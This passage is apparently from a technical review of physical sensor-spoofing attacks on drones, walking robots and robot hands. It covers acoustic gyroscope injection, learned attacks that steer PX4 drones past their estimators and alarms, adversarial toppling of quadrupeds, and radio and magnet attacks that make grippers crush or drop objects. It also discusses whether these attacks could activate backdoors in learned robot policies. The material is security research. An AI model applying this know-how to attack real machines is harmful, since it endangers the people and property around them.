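A trigger requires a particular reading, which noise would produce only by chance. In 2017, Trippel and colleagues presented WALNUT, a set of attacks that used sound to shape the output of accelerometers. According to Tu and colleagues, Trippel's group produced steady offsets only on bare sensors wired to a test board, where they had access to the sampling process and the live readings. Another method, overloading the sensor's amplifier, worked only on sensors with a vulnerable amplifier, and the amplifier's design fixed the direction of the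 offset. Trippel and colleagues used a one-directional false output from a phone to drive a toy car that was controlled by moving the phone.

One proposed defence adds a random delay before each reading, so that successive readings no longer catch the vibration at the same point. Gao and colleagues note that this causes measurement errors that grow over time. More seriously, Jeong and colleagues found that random delays scatter the false signal across many frequencies, as an irregular clock does, which makes the drone harder for an attacker to steer but easier to crash.

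Tu and colleagues worked with complete devices, without access to their internals. They made the slow wave lopsided rather than trying to hold a constant reading. Left alone, the wave has little lasting effect on a calculated angle, because the false rotation in one half of the cycle cancels that in the other. In one method, they turned the sound up while the wave pointed the way they wanted and down while it pointed the other way. In the other, they changed the pitch slightly whenever the wave was about to change direction, which made it turn back and kept the false rotation in the same direction.

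If the false rotation peaks at A, its average over a cycle is at most A/π with the first method and 2A/π with the second. A peak of 10 degrees per second would add at most about 3.2 or 6.4 degrees to the calculated angle every second. On two motionless phones, the averages were 15% and 58% of the peak, compared with the theoretical maximums of 32% and 64%. The first phone lay half a metre from the speaker, and its readings added up to almost three full turns within 25 seconds.

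Of the 25 devices in the study, Tu and colleagues could push 17 in a chosen direction and two more to a very limited extent. They could only disrupt another four, and two did not react. They saw effects from as far as 7.8 metres away, on a small balancing robot. They estimate that to control a device, an attacker must move in to between a third and a half of its maximum distance.

The targets stayed in place. The team lifted the self-balancing scooters' wheels off the ground so that the motors could speed up without changing the scooter's tilt. On the road, the scooter would have moved, and its true readings would have changed. The paper lists two limitations: moving targets, and riders whose own movements could counter the attack. The attackers also had to watch how a device reacted and adjust the sound by hand, and they usually needed 10 to 60 seconds to gain control.

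The effect of a false angle depended on the software. Camera stabilisers use an accelerometer to sense which way is down and gradually correct the calculated tilt, so the error reached a maximum and stopped growing. A motor-driven screwdriver had no such correction, so its false angle remained after the sound stopped, and the motor kept turning. Similarly, the stored touchdown signal on Mars Polar Lander remained after the jolt that caused it.

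### Several axes and moving targets

Gao and colleagues returned to the constant offset and compensated for the drifting sampling rate. This let them choose the size of the false reading as well as its direction. They tested the method, called KITE, under increasingly difficult conditions. The spread in the table is the standard deviation, which measures how far readings typically fall from their average.

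| Target | Source of the sound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Motionless IMU chip | Speaker 2 metres away | Chosen rotation of 2 degrees per second; average 2.03, spread 0.08 |
| IMU chip on a slowly turning table | Speaker 2 metres away | Chosen value added to the real rotation; spread about 0.2 |
| Two-wheeled balancing robot, moving slowly | Speaker up to 3 metres away | Chosen rotation of 2 degrees per second; spread 0.18 |
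| Small drones in flight | Speaker, no contact | Noise; drones crashed; spread 1.31 on one of them |
| Drones in flight | Device attached to the drone | Controlled false readings; spread 0.08 |

When the previously motionless chip actually rotated at 2 degrees per second, its readings had a spread of 0.07. A check only for unusual noise could hardly have distinguished the false rotation from the real one.

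Sound from one speaker usually disturbs more than one reading, mainly those from the accelerometer axis that points towards the speaker and the gyroscope axes at right angles to that axis. To control the direction of a false rotation, Gao and colleagues placed three speakers around the target and adjusted each separately. On a drone standing still, the false rotation came within 9 degrees of the intended direction. On a phone, up to 99% of the vibration's energy went into the intended axis.

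A moving target is harder to attack because the sound has to arrive at the right point in its cycle. At 5,000 cycles per second, a sound wave in air is about 7 centimetres long. If the target moves 3.5 centimetres away, the wave arrives half a cycle late and the false reading changes sign. Higher pitches have shorter waves, so even smaller movements have the same effect. Gao and colleagues tracked the target with a camera and corrected for the distance, but the calculation took two seconds. That was fast enough for a robot moving at a steady, low speed, but too slow for a drone, whose movement in all directions they could not predict.

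For drones in flight, they therefore attached a small device that sent vibrations through the shell. The device stayed at a fixed distance from the sensor, and its own IMU measured the drone's real motion. This let them steer a drone off its planned route. An attacker needs physical access to the drone once beforehand to attach the device, for example during maintenance.

A second IMU does not necessarily help, since the drone's flight controller had two IMUs of different types and both were vulnerable. Gao and colleagues also doubt that muffling materials would stop vibrations that travel through the shell. They suggest alternating between slightly longer and slightly shorter sampling intervals, which should distort the false signal with less loss of accuracy than random delays. They support this with a theoretical analysis.

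*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) describes acoustic attacks on a gimbal, the motorised mount that keeps a drone's camera steady. When the gimbal's gyroscope registers a false rotation, the motors turn the camera the other way. The attackers aimed to shift the picture so that software following one person would switch to another. They pushed the camera in a chosen direction without setting an exact reading. Whenever the camera began to swing back, they shifted the sound by half a cycle to reverse the false rotation.

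The paper reports an overall success rate of 95.5%, but this includes trials in which the software merely lost its target, and most trials took place on a bench. In flight, with the drone hovering at about 5 metres and a vibrating device fixed to the gimbal, the software switched to the wrong person in 60% of trials and lost its target in another 20%. The attack also worked without contact, but only on the bench, with a speaker about 10 centimetres below the gimbal. On the most fully tested gimbal, the camera moved about ten times as much from side to side as in its other two directions.

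### Radio signals in the wiring

Radio waves can enter through the wiring between a sensor and the converter that turns its voltage into numbers. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, explain that the metal tracks on a circuit board can act as unintended antennas. The radio signal is much too fast to be a real measurement, but it can still leave a constant offset, because the converter's components do not respond in exact proportion to their input. In a simple case,

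output = a₁ × v + a₂ × v²

where v is the incoming voltage and a₂ is small. If v swings evenly between −V and +V as a sine wave, the first term averages to zero. The second is never negative when a₂ is positive, and averages a₂ × V² ÷ 2. With a₂ = 0.02, a signal of strength 1 shifts the output by 0.01, and one of strength 2 shifts it by 0.04. The attacker can adjust the size of this offset through the strength of the signal, but the circuit determines its direction.

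The survey cites experiments by Foo Kune and colleagues in which weak radio signals caused implanted heart devices to withhold pacing or deliver shocks.

Many motion sensors convert their readings to digital form inside the chip, as did ten of the 15 gyroscopes in Son and colleagues' tests, including all seven that resonated. Sound can still corrupt these readings because it moves the sensor's mass before the conversion. A radio signal picked up by the wire to the flight controller acts on digital data instead, so a small shift in voltage has no effect unless it changes a bit. Random bit errors would make readings jump or go missing, which could be enough to crash a drone. To produce a chosen value, the attacker would have to change the right bits in every message. A checksum, a short code sent with the data to reveal errors, could expose most accidental changes, but the controller would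 still have no valid reading while the interference lasted.

### Could an attacker hold one reading at an exact value?

An attacker could bring the readings of a motionless sensor very close to a chosen value. In Gao and colleagues' test at 2 degrees per second, the readings stayed within about 0.16 degrees per second (0.003 radians per second) of that value. The simulated backdoors were trained on exact values, but a trained network may well respond to readings that close.

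The size of the false reading is a tighter limit. Gao and colleagues produced false rotation readings of up to 50 degrees per second, below the walker's trigger, which Ma and colleagues describe as a rotation speed of 3.14 radians (180 degrees) per second. One phone in Tu and colleagues' tests peaked at 271 degrees per second, but its readings rose and fell in a wave, so they would have passed through the trigger value without staying there.

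On a moving robot, the sensor reports the real rotation plus the false one. To hold the total at 20 degrees per second, the attacker has to add 15 when the body turns at 5 and 25 when it turns at −5. Gao and colleagues cancelled the real rotation in the readings of a gyroscope on a table turning at a constant speed of up to 4 degrees per second, bringing the average reading close to zero. A walking robot's body speeds up and slows down within every stride, much too fast for a camera system with a two-second delay. A device attached to the robot could measure the motion directly, but an attacker who can attach one is no longer acting entirely from outside.

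If the policy receives an angle instead of a rotation speed, the attacker can only change that angle through the state estimator. Suppose the robot stands still, the false rotation is 2 degrees per second, and the estimator uses gravity to remove a fifth of the tilt error every second. The error grows until the correction reaches 2 degrees per second, which happens at 10 degrees. In principle, an attacker could choose a false rotation that makes the estimated tilt settle at a particular value, but a robot that is free to move, like the simulated walker, would react before the estimate reached that value.

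None of these experiments used a walking robot. Sabouri rated four-legged robots' tolerance as low, which suggests that such a robot might fall while the attacker was still adjusting the sound.

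## Steering an unmodified controller through its motion readings

An attacker who cannot hold a gyroscope's reading at an exact value may still be able to steer a machine, even if its controller has no hidden behaviour. The controller already reacts to every rotation in the gyroscope's readings, and a small constant error is enough to tilt a drone. Han and Kim (2026), in *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion*, used such errors against PX4 and ArduPilot, the two most prominent open-source drone autopilots. They steered simulated drones, and then real ones, into a region they had chosen. They added the errors in software, so their results show what a successful signal injection could do but not whether an attacker could achieve one.

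### One reading, two paths

Both autopilots control a drone with three loops, one inside another. The outermost loop compares the drone's position with its target position and calculates the tilt needed to reach it. The middle loop compares that tilt with the drone's estimated tilt and calculates how fast the drone should rotate. The innermost loop, called the rate controller, compares that rotation speed with the gyroscope reading and sets the motors.

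The gyroscope delivers about 200 readings a second, which reach the rate controller almost at once through what Han and Kim call the fast path. Every gyroscope also has a bias, a small error that changes slowly, so the software subtracts an estimate of the bias from each reading. That estimate comes through a slow path. The state estimator, an extended Kalman filter, needs GPS to calculate it. On real drones, GPS typically updates only 5 to 10 times a second, and the estimator sends a new bias estimate once a second. An injected error therefore changes the motor commands before the estimator can begin to correct it.

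Suppose a drone is hovering and an attacker adds 0.06 radians per second (3.4 degrees per second) to the gyroscope's roll axis. The desired turning speed is zero but the reading is 0.06, so the rate controller makes the drone roll the other way at 0.06 radians per second. The reading is now zero, and the drone is steadily tipping over. After one second it has tilted by 0.06 radians, and part of the rotors' thrust pushes it sideways:

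sideways acceleration = g × sin(0.06) ≈ 9.8 × 0.06 ≈ 0.6 metres per second squared

In Han and Kim's simulations, the tilt was 3.3 degrees one second into the attack, fell to half a degree by three seconds, then rose to 9.7 degrees at five seconds and 38 at nine. The bias alone would add up to 31 degrees in nine seconds, so the outer loops, which were working from wrong estimates, probably made the tilt worse.

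### Why the correction comes late

The gyroscope is the drone's only sensor for turning speed, so the estimator can't check its readings directly against another sensor. It can detect a false rotation only after the rotation has produced a wrong tilt, the tilt has led to an unexpected speed, and that speed has caused a drift in position that disagrees with GPS. An accelerometer is easier to check because its readings add up to a speed, which GPS also measures.

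A short calculation shows how much this matters. If the accelerometer has a false reading b, the calculated speed is wrong by b × t after t seconds. If the gyroscope has a false rotation ω, the tilt grows as ω × t and the sideways acceleration as g × ω × t, so the unexplained speed is

g × ω × t² ÷ 2

With b = 0.6 and ω = 0.06, the errors after a tenth of a second are 0.06 and 0.003 metres per second. The gyroscope's error, the smaller of the two, is far too small for an ordinary GPS receiver to detect. After a full second, it has moved the drone only about 10 centimetres.

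Han and Kim compared the two kinds of bias in PX4, with 50 simulated flights for each sensor. They sized the biases to have similar physical effects in the first second.

| | Gyroscope | Accelerometer |
|---|---|---|
| Injected bias | 0.06 radians per second | 0.6 metres per second squared |
| Correction begins after | 2.46 seconds | 0.14 seconds |
| Greatest drift, on average | 404 metres | 2.2 metres |
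| Time until greatest drift | 49 seconds | 3 seconds |

The simulated GPS updated 20 times a second, at least twice as often as the GPS on most real drones, so a real autopilot might take longer to start correcting. The maximum drift varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 125 metres.

The early part of the flight was much more predictable. A bias on the roll axis put the drones an average of 260 metres to the left after 17 seconds, with a spread of only about 10 metres. A bias on the pitch axis put them an average of 156 metres ahead after 14 seconds, with a similar spread. After that the paths separated quickly, because the estimator corrected the bias at a different pace in each flight.

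### A filter that resisted the gyroscope alone

An earlier study, *Sensor CON-Fusion* (Nashimoto, Suzuki and colleagues, 2018), seems to point the other way. It examined a Kalman filter that estimates inclination by combining a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer. According to Han and Kim, the filter relied heavily on the accelerometer and magnetometer when there was little noise, which suppressed an attack on the gyroscope alone. The survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) reports that the attackers had to falsify all three sensors in a particular order, using both sound and magnetism, to control the estimate. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen cite the work as evidence that an attacker can get round sensor fusion, but it is equally evidence that fusion makes the attack harder, since falsifying one sensor was not enough.

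Han and Kim reply that Nashimoto and colleagues studied the filter in isolation. In a complete autopilot, the false reading also goes straight to the rate controller, and the drone tilts before the filter can respond.

This explains the first movement but not a drift of 400 metres. Suppose the estimated tilt were always correct, and the middle loop commanded the drone to turn back at 5 radians per second for each radian of tilt. The drone would stop tipping once this command cancelled the false 0.06 radians per second, at a tilt of 0.06 ÷ 5 = 0.012 radians, or 0.7 degrees. The outermost loop would then correct for even that small tilt. A large drift is possible only because the estimator calculates the tilt from the same gyroscope, so the estimated tilt is wrong too.

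The two studies differ mainly in what can correct that estimate. A device at rest can use gravity to correct a false tilt, as the camera stabilisers did. But a quadcopter's rotors always push along its own vertical axis, so apart from the effect of air resistance, its accelerometer gives much the same reading whether the drone hovers level or slides sideways at an angle. The magnetometer mainly shows heading, which leaves GPS, with the delay described above. Nashimoto and colleagues' finding may therefore still hold for machines that stand on the ground, and Han and Kim's for those held up by rotors.

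### Learning to stay ahead of the correction

A drone's estimator gradually learns a constant bias and subtracts it, so an attacker cannot use one to steer the drone to a chosen place. To keep the drone moving, the attacker has to keep changing the bias so that it differs from the estimator's current estimate, which an outsider cannot see.

Han and Kim trained a neural network to do this by trial and error in a simulator. Once a second, it sets one bias for the roll axis and another for the pitch axis, each no larger than 0.06 radians per second, well below the level at which PX4 flags its gyroscope as faulty. Its only inputs are its previous output and information that someone watching the drone could collect, such as position, speed and tilt. It also has a memory, so it can learn how the estimator tends to respond over time. During training, a second network that scored these outputs had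 access to the estimator's internal figures, but the attacker does not need this second network afterwards.

In one successful run, the network held the roll bias at its limit for seven seconds, which gave the drone momentum towards the target. It then changed both biases every second until the drone arrived, after 44 seconds. The estimator's own bias figures stayed close to zero throughout.

The target was a circle on the map with a radius of 10 metres, and the drones started 220 metres from its centre, in 12 different directions. The learned attack brought them into the circle in 85.1% of 1,200 attempts. Simpler methods did much worse in 24 attempts each. Random biases and a constant bias aimed at the target never succeeded, and a bias that the attacker re-aimed every second succeeded five times. When the re-aimed bias worked, it took 151 seconds on average, compared with 55 for the learned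 attack.

Success meant entering the circle at any height up to 120 metres. When the drone also had to come within 10 metres of a point in the air, the success rate fell to 59.1%, because tilting a drone gives little control over its height. The drone did not have to stop, and it sometimes overshot.

Han and Kim next added errors to the attacker's view of the drone, using error sizes from a published camera-tracking system, and dropped or delayed some of the injected biases. The success rate was 87.2%, no worse than before. A dropped bias mattered little because the network received an updated view of the drone a second later and output a new bias. The same network also worked on ArduPilot without retraining, succeeding in 54% to 88% of attempts depending on the drone's frame. These figures are rough because there were only 24 attempts per frame.

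The autopilot's emergency functions offered limited protection. The alarm for a faulty gyroscope never went off. In 213 of 1,048 successful attacks, other alarms made the drone start landing or returning home, but it left the emergency mode after about two seconds on average and the attack went on. This count covers only successful attacks, so it doesn't measure how often an emergency landing saved a drone.

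### Seven flights with a bias added in software

Han and Kim then flew two models of quadcopter running PX4, with a safety rope that stayed slack. Each flight began at a height of 10 metres, about 52 metres from the centre of a target region with the same 10-metre radius. The drone reached the region in all seven flights, in 8 to 22 seconds, and no emergency function intervened. Gusts reached 7.9 metres per second, and about one injected command in eight was late because an earlier one had been lost.

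These flights test only how a real drone responds to a biased gyroscope. Han and Kim's conference slides list both the spoofing and the observation as emulated. The team sent the bias to the autopilot over a radio link, which an outsider would not have, and the autopilot's software added it to the readings. The team had no equipment to track the drone from outside, so it trained a new version of the network that used the drone's own GPS and motion sensor data, which an outsider would also lack. This version subtracted the injected bias from the gyroscope reading to recover the true rotation.

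Han and Kim assume that the attacker can set the bias on two axes and hold each value for a second, and they describe their results as an upper bound on steering capability. To support this assumption, they cite work in which Gao's group used an attached device to hold a false rotation reading of 5 degrees per second on a flying PX4 drone, which is more than the 3.4 degrees per second Han and Kim's attack needs. But the attack also has to set the size and direction of the error on each axis separately, and the drone was standing still when Gao's group controlled the direction.

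The attack is still less demanding than delivering a trigger. The attacker only needs to cause an error of roughly the right size and direction, and can correct a mistake in the next second.

### Searching for a fall

A walking robot leaves an attacker less time than a hovering drone does. It also uses its estimated tilt at every step to decide where to put its feet. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at ETH Zurich looked for small disturbances that would make ANYmal, a four-legged robot, fall over. Their main target was a learned policy that a winning team had used in the Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The policy had rarely failed in the field.

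Trying random disturbances is a poor way to find such a policy's weaknesses, because a harmful sequence may need dozens of small changes in the right order. The team trained a second neural network, the adversary, to find a harmful sequence. The adversary receives the same observations as the walking policy and chooses new disturbances 50 times a second. It loses a point for every time step the robot stays up, and earns smaller rewards for tilting it, shaking it or overloading its motors. Without the rewards for tilting and shaking, the adversary took more than twice as long to learn.

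The limits on the disturbances came from experience with real robots:

| What the adversary could change | Limit |
|---|---|
| Commanded speed, forwards and sideways | ±0.5 metres per second |
| Commanded turning speed | ±0.5 radians per second |
| Estimated roll, pitch and heading | ±3 degrees |
| Force on each foot, per direction | ±15 newtons |

The three-degree limit is realistic, because motion-capture cameras showed that ANYmal's estimator was sometimes wrong by almost that much when the robot walked across a flat indoor floor. The team left the joint sensors alone because their errors are negligible. It also limited how quickly the disturbances could change, since an unrestricted adversary tended to switch between the two extremes, which real errors seldom do.

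False orientation readings of up to 3 degrees, combined with hostile speed commands, made the robot lose its balance on flat ground, both in simulation and in reality. The engineers stopped the real test just before the robot hit the floor. When they scaled the orientation errors down to 2 degrees, the robot stayed upright in both cases. They fed the false values to the real robot through software and applied no forces to it in this test because they could not reproduce the forces accurately.

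In simulation, the adversary failed when it could use only the false orientation, only the commands or only the forces, but succeeded with any two of them. Someone who could disturb ANYmal's IMU but not its commands would therefore have needed either a disturbance from the ground, such as a slippery patch at the right moment, or an orientation error larger than 3 degrees.

Timing is another obstacle. The adversary could shift the estimated orientation by 0.3 degrees at each step, or 15 degrees per second, and Gao and colleagues produced false rotations several times faster than that. But the adversary also reacted to the robot's joints and body every 20 milliseconds, far too fast for Gao and colleagues' two-second tracking system. Spoofing the gyroscope would also change the rotation speed that the policy receives, which Shi and colleagues left untouched. The fall is therefore good evidence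 that small, well-timed errors can defeat a robust policy, but weak evidence that anyone could produce those errors with sound.

Ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem. On a simpler walking policy, four standard tests with random pushes caused no falls in 1,000 simulated trials, while an adversary limited to the same forces succeeded every time. The team also invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to try to topple the simulated robot, using joysticks to push it and change its commands. Each had five minutes, and three of them succeeded. The fastest averaged 4 seconds, compared with 1.4 for an adversary slowed down to give people a fair chance.

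Controllers that don't use neural networks can have the same weakness. Under the same limits on commands and orientation, an adversary also toppled a simulated robot whose controller used model predictive control, a conventional method that plans each movement from equations of motion.

### Retraining against the adversary

The same adversary can also be used to train the controller. Shi and colleagues continued training the contest-winning policy in simulation, and in 5% of cases replaced the usual random disturbances with the adversary's. They kept the share low because a robot that falls too often in training learns to move too cautiously. They then trained new adversaries against the improved policy, and these failed even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also withstood them while an operator disturbed it further. Its accuracy in following speed commands hardly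 changed.

Retraining repairs only the weaknesses the adversary has found. In one demonstration, the team deliberately trained a policy without sideways pushes. The first adversary made the robot fall by pushing it to the left, and retraining made it steadier on that side. A second adversary then succeeded by pushing to the right, so the policy needed another round of retraining. The method cannot guarantee that no weaknesses remain, and it left out the 208 height measurements that the contest-winning policy uses to judge the ground ahead.

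Later work has tried to make the attacker more selective. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker that knows every parameter of the policy but alters only the observations, concentrating on the readings that influence the policy most. Under this attack, a simulated ANYmal running at 3.7 metres per second fell in four of ten runs on flat ground, three of ten on hills and three of ten among obstacles. Random noise of the same size caused one fall across the same number of runs.

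So false observations alone can make a walking robot fall, although they did not in Shi and colleagues' tests. Conditions here were much more favourable to the attacker, because the policy was simpler and ran fast, and the attack could change all 34 numbers in the observation, including the joint angles. Two older methods that spread their changes evenly caused just as many falls on flat ground, so choosing the readings carefully mainly slowed the robot down further. After brief retraining, the robot lost less than 5% of the points it could earn when attacked on flat ground, compared with more than 20% under the strongest attacks before.

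Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, instead trained an adversary to choose when to interfere. It is penalized slightly for each step at which it interferes, so it learns to wait until the robot is vulnerable. In one simulated run, it did nothing while a Unitree G1 humanoid walked on level ground, then interfered a few times as the robot stepped onto a staircase, and the robot fell. This adversary can change the motor commands as well as the observations, and it receives information from the simulator that no real sensor provides.

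The results show how little protection random disturbances give during training. The table lists how often the simulated humanoid completed its task.

| Training of the walking policy | Random disturbances in the test | Adversary in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| Random disturbances | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Zhang, Cao and colleagues also compared the last two policies on a real G1, with 20 attempts on each kind of ground. Training with the adversary raised the success rate from 45% to 85% on stairs and from 55% to 90% on slopes, with smaller gains on gravel, sand and grass. Nobody attacked the robot in these trials, so they show that the training helps with ordinary trips and slips, but not how the real robot would cope with deliberately falsified readings.

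Few researchers have studied physical attacks on the motion sensors of walking robots. The work on four-legged robots that Sabouri highlights includes a Bluetooth exploit, published software flaws and the manipulation of a robot's language model, but no attempt to disturb an IMU while the robot walks.

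## False touch and force readings in robot hands

A robot hand closes until its touch sensors register enough force, so a false reading can make it crush an object or drop it. Three studies published in 2026 produced such readings without touching the hand. Two used radio-frequency interference, and the third used small magnets hidden on the object.

Most of the sensors in these studies are either resistive or magnetic. A resistive sensor is a grid of crossing electrodes, separated by a material that conducts better under pressure. A magnetic sensor has a magnet embedded in soft rubber above several magnetometers, chips that measure magnetic fields. Pressing or dragging the rubber moves the magnet, and software converts the change in the field into a force with three components, one into the surface and two along it.

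### When the reading falls to zero

Suppose a hand holds a bottle at its target force of 35 newtons. At each step, the controller changes the grip by half the difference between the target and the sensor reading. An attacker then makes the reading fall to zero. The real grip is still 35 newtons, but the controller calculates a shortfall of 35 newtons and adds 17.5. The next adjustments depend on whether the sensor is stuck at zero or still responds to pressure but reads 35 newtons too low.

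| Step | Real grip, sensor stuck | Reading | Real grip, sensor 35 too low | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| 1 | 52.5 | 0 | 52.5 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 70 | 0 | 61.3 | 26.3 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 0 | 65.6 | 30.6 |

If the sensor is stuck below the target, the grip tightens until the motor reaches its limit or the bottle breaks. If the sensor reads too low by a constant amount, the grip settles at 70 newtons, where the reading returns to the 35-newton target. If the sensor reads 20 newtons too high, the controller loosens the grip to an actual force of 15 newtons, and a bottle that needs 25 to stay in place falls.

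Kong, Zhang and Chau (2026), in *Phantom Force*, simulated only the start of the first case. A gripper held an object with about 35 newtons of force, and the force reading dropped to almost zero while the real force stayed the same. They inferred that a controller would then squeeze harder, but did not simulate that response.

Their laboratory test produced a different effect. They pressed calibration weights onto a magnetic fingertip sensor while a probe less than a centimetre away emitted radio-frequency interference. The reported force averaged 9.2 times the true force, which would make a force-regulating hand loosen its grip. The standard deviation was 8.9, so the attack strongly disturbed the reading but did not set it to a chosen value. The direction of the force also changed, by 65 degrees according to the paper's headline figure, although the average cosine it reports, 0.56, corresponds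 to about 56 degrees. A classifier that had identified the weights with about 95% precision got none of them right during the attack.

In one test in *GhostTac* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), interference made the sensor on a commercial robot hand report 65,535 grams, the largest number that 16 bits can hold, and then zero. The reading stayed at zero after the signal stopped, until the team restarted the hardware. *GhostTac* does not report how a grip controller would have behaved while the reading was stuck.

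### How an amplifier turns radio waves into a steady force

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to control the readings rather than disable the sensor. As with motion sensors, a high-frequency radio signal that the wiring picks up can add a constant offset to the reading. Here the offset arises in the amplifier that boosts the sensor's weak output.

The current through the amplifier's input transistors rises exponentially with voltage, in proportion to e^(V/V_T), where V_T is about 25 millivolts at room temperature. Raising the voltage by 10 millivolts multiplies the current by 1.49, and lowering it by 10 multiplies the current by 0.67. These two factors average 1.08, not 1, so the upward swings add more than the downward swings remove. For a full wave that swings by V in each direction, the squared term in the transistor's response gives

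average increase in current ≈ V² ÷ (4 × V_T²)

A 10-millivolt oscillation raises the average current by about 4%, and a 20-millivolt oscillation raises it by about 16%. The later stages of the amplifier are too slow to pass on the oscillation, but they amplify this increase as they would a real signal. A filter after the amplifier cannot remove the increase, because it looks the same as a steady push on the sensor.

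The false force grows in proportion to the radio signal's power, because both are proportional to the square of the signal's voltage. Its direction depends on the signal's frequency, because stray capacitance and inductance in the circuit change how the transistor responds. In a bench test on a single transistor, one frequency raised the output by 0.13 volts and another lowered it by 0.27 volts. An attacker can therefore switch between making the hand crush an object and making it drop the object by changing the frequency.

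The team tested 15 sensors from eight manufacturers, 14 of them resistive and one capacitive. They could raise and lower the readings of all 15 and disable 13. However, they counted any change larger than the sensor's own noise as a success, and the average false increase at each sensing point ranged from 5 grams on one sensor to 127 kilograms on another.

In grasping tests with a robot arm and hand, lowering the readings made the hand deform a paper cup and a silicone model of a human hand. Raising them made it drop glass bottles and an intravenous infusion device. The effects appeared in all ten trials. An average error of just over 20 grams per sensing point made the hand visibly squeeze a plastic bottle, and just over 7 grams made the hand drop it.

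### Placing false pressure on the grid

To locate a touch, a resistive sensor applies a voltage to one row of its grid at a time and reads all the columns at once. If a grid has ten rows and the sensor spends 0.3 milliseconds on each, a burst of interference between 0.9 and 1.2 milliseconds after the start of the scan changes only the readings from row four. A longer burst affects more rows. If the attacker repeats the burst at the same point in every scan, the false pressure seems to stay in place. If each burst comes slightly later in the scan than the one before, the pressure seems to move across the grid, as it would if an object were slipping.

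Wang and colleagues used such patterns against software that detects slipping by tracking the centre of pressure. They could hide a real slip or fake one, and the results were consistent over ten tests of each. They also fooled a classifier that identified four materials by touch, although it was trained and validated on only 80 samples.

The attacker has to know when each scan starts, which the team worked out from the sensor's faint radio emissions. Without them, the false pressure lands on a row the attacker cannot predict, but it stays on that row. The team could not reliably choose a column, because the electronics read all the columns together and the interference reaches many of them. The attack would therefore suit a backdoor triggered by pressure along a whole row better than one triggered by pressure at a single point, which would be difficult to activate this way.

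### A magnet hidden on the object

In *PhantomTac*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked magnetic sensors with a thin tag of small permanent magnets hidden under a label on the object. The tag needs no power, and the attacker can leave after attaching it.

The field of a small magnet falls with the cube of the distance r:

field strength ∝ 1 ÷ r³

Doubling the distance from a magnet reduces its field to an eighth. A magnetic touch sensor relies on this steep drop to detect slight movements of its embedded magnet. Some manufacturers subtract neighbouring magnetometers' readings from one another to remove outside fields. The table uses invented field strengths to show how this works for two magnetometers 2 millimetres apart, in line with the source of the field.

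| Source | Distance to nearer magnetometer | Nearer reading | Further reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | Very large | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Loudspeaker | 100 millimetres | 50 | 47 | 3 |
| Small magnet | 3 millimetres | 50 | 11 | 39 |

The loudspeaker's field is nearly the same at both magnetometers, so almost all of it cancels. Most of the close magnet's field remains, and the software treats it as movement of the sensor's own magnet.

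The team placed everyday electronics and a small magnet 10 millimetres from two manufacturers' sensors. On one sensor, the electronics had no lasting effect, but the magnet produced a false force reading of 1.53 newtons, even though a pair of earphones had a stronger field at that distance. The earphones' magnets may sit deeper inside their casing, which would make their field change more gradually across the sensor. The other sensor also gave false readings near the electronics.

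The team bought a sensor of the same model and recorded 882 readings while moving magnets over its surface, to learn how to control the false force. They used the readings to predict where a magnet would produce a false force mainly into the surface. One magnet in the right place added about 4.2 newtons in that direction and no more than 0.7 in the others. Turning a magnet over reversed the false force.

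They then tested tags on a robot arm that picks up a small box. Its controller tightens the gripper when the force reading is below 1.3 newtons and loosens it above 2. The arm lifts the box after five readings in a row within that range, which takes a tenth of a second. Without a tag, the gripper touched the box after about 5 seconds, and the reading reached the range at 6.5 seconds. With a tag that raised the reading, the reading reached the range at 4.5 seconds, before the gripper had a firm hold, and the arm dropped the box. With a tag that lowered the reading, the gripper kept closing until about 9 seconds and crushed the box.

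A humanoid robot with the same kind of sensor on the back of its hand was supposed to stop when it touched a vase. A raised reading made the robot stop before contact, and a lowered one made it push the vase over.

The success rate stayed above 95% when the gripper was up to 8 millimetres from its intended position, and dropped at 9. The team made 20 attempts at each distance in each of four directions. The 8-millimetre tolerance is useful in practice because a mobile robot in an earlier study that the team cites had an average position error below 6 millimetres. The success rate covers only tags that raise the reading, and the paper gives no comparable rate for crushing. The paper also describes false sideways forces as a way to loosen a grip, but the robot tests falsified only the force into the surface.

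A tag might also activate a backdoor. As the gripper approaches the tag, the false force rises from zero, so it passes through every value below its maximum. A policy trained to respond to one of those values might receive it for a reading or two, although the force could skip a narrow range between readings. None of the three studies tested a backdoored policy. Their grip controllers followed fixed rules, and the learned components they attacked were classifiers.

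Learned policies increasingly take force or torque as input. *Wrench-ACT* (2026) lists several recent examples, including TA-VLA, which feeds joint torques into a vision-language-action model (a large model that turns images and instructions into movements).

### Distance and preparation

Kong's group attacked from less than a centimetre away. With a compact antenna, Wang and colleagues could disable a hand's palm sensor from up to 40 centimetres away. With a more powerful antenna, they made the hand squeeze a bottle from 3 metres away, and the attack also worked through a window, a wooden door and a wall. They suggest that an attacker could hide the equipment in a bag or under a table, but their experiments used laboratory equipment. The magnetic tag works only within millimetres, so the attacker has to handle the object beforehand and predict roughly where the robot will grip it.

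Both GhostTac and PhantomTac also require the attacker to study an identical sensor in advance. Wang's group found effective signals by trying many frequencies while watching the sensor's output, which an outsider could not see on someone else's robot. Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed more than 80 papers on deliberate electromagnetic interference and found that almost all attacks that aimed for a particular value assumed the attacker could see the output while adjusting the signal. Small changes in distance or angle also alter how much of the signal gets in.

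The false force is proportional to the power that reaches the sensor, which falls roughly with the square of the distance. By this estimate, a false force of 400 grams drops to about 330 if the hand moves from 30 to 33 centimetres away. That might still make the hand release a bottle, but it could fail to set off a trigger that requires a value close to 400. Robot hands constantly move this far, and Wang's group expects the attack to weaken when the hand moves rapidly, unless the attacker tracks it.

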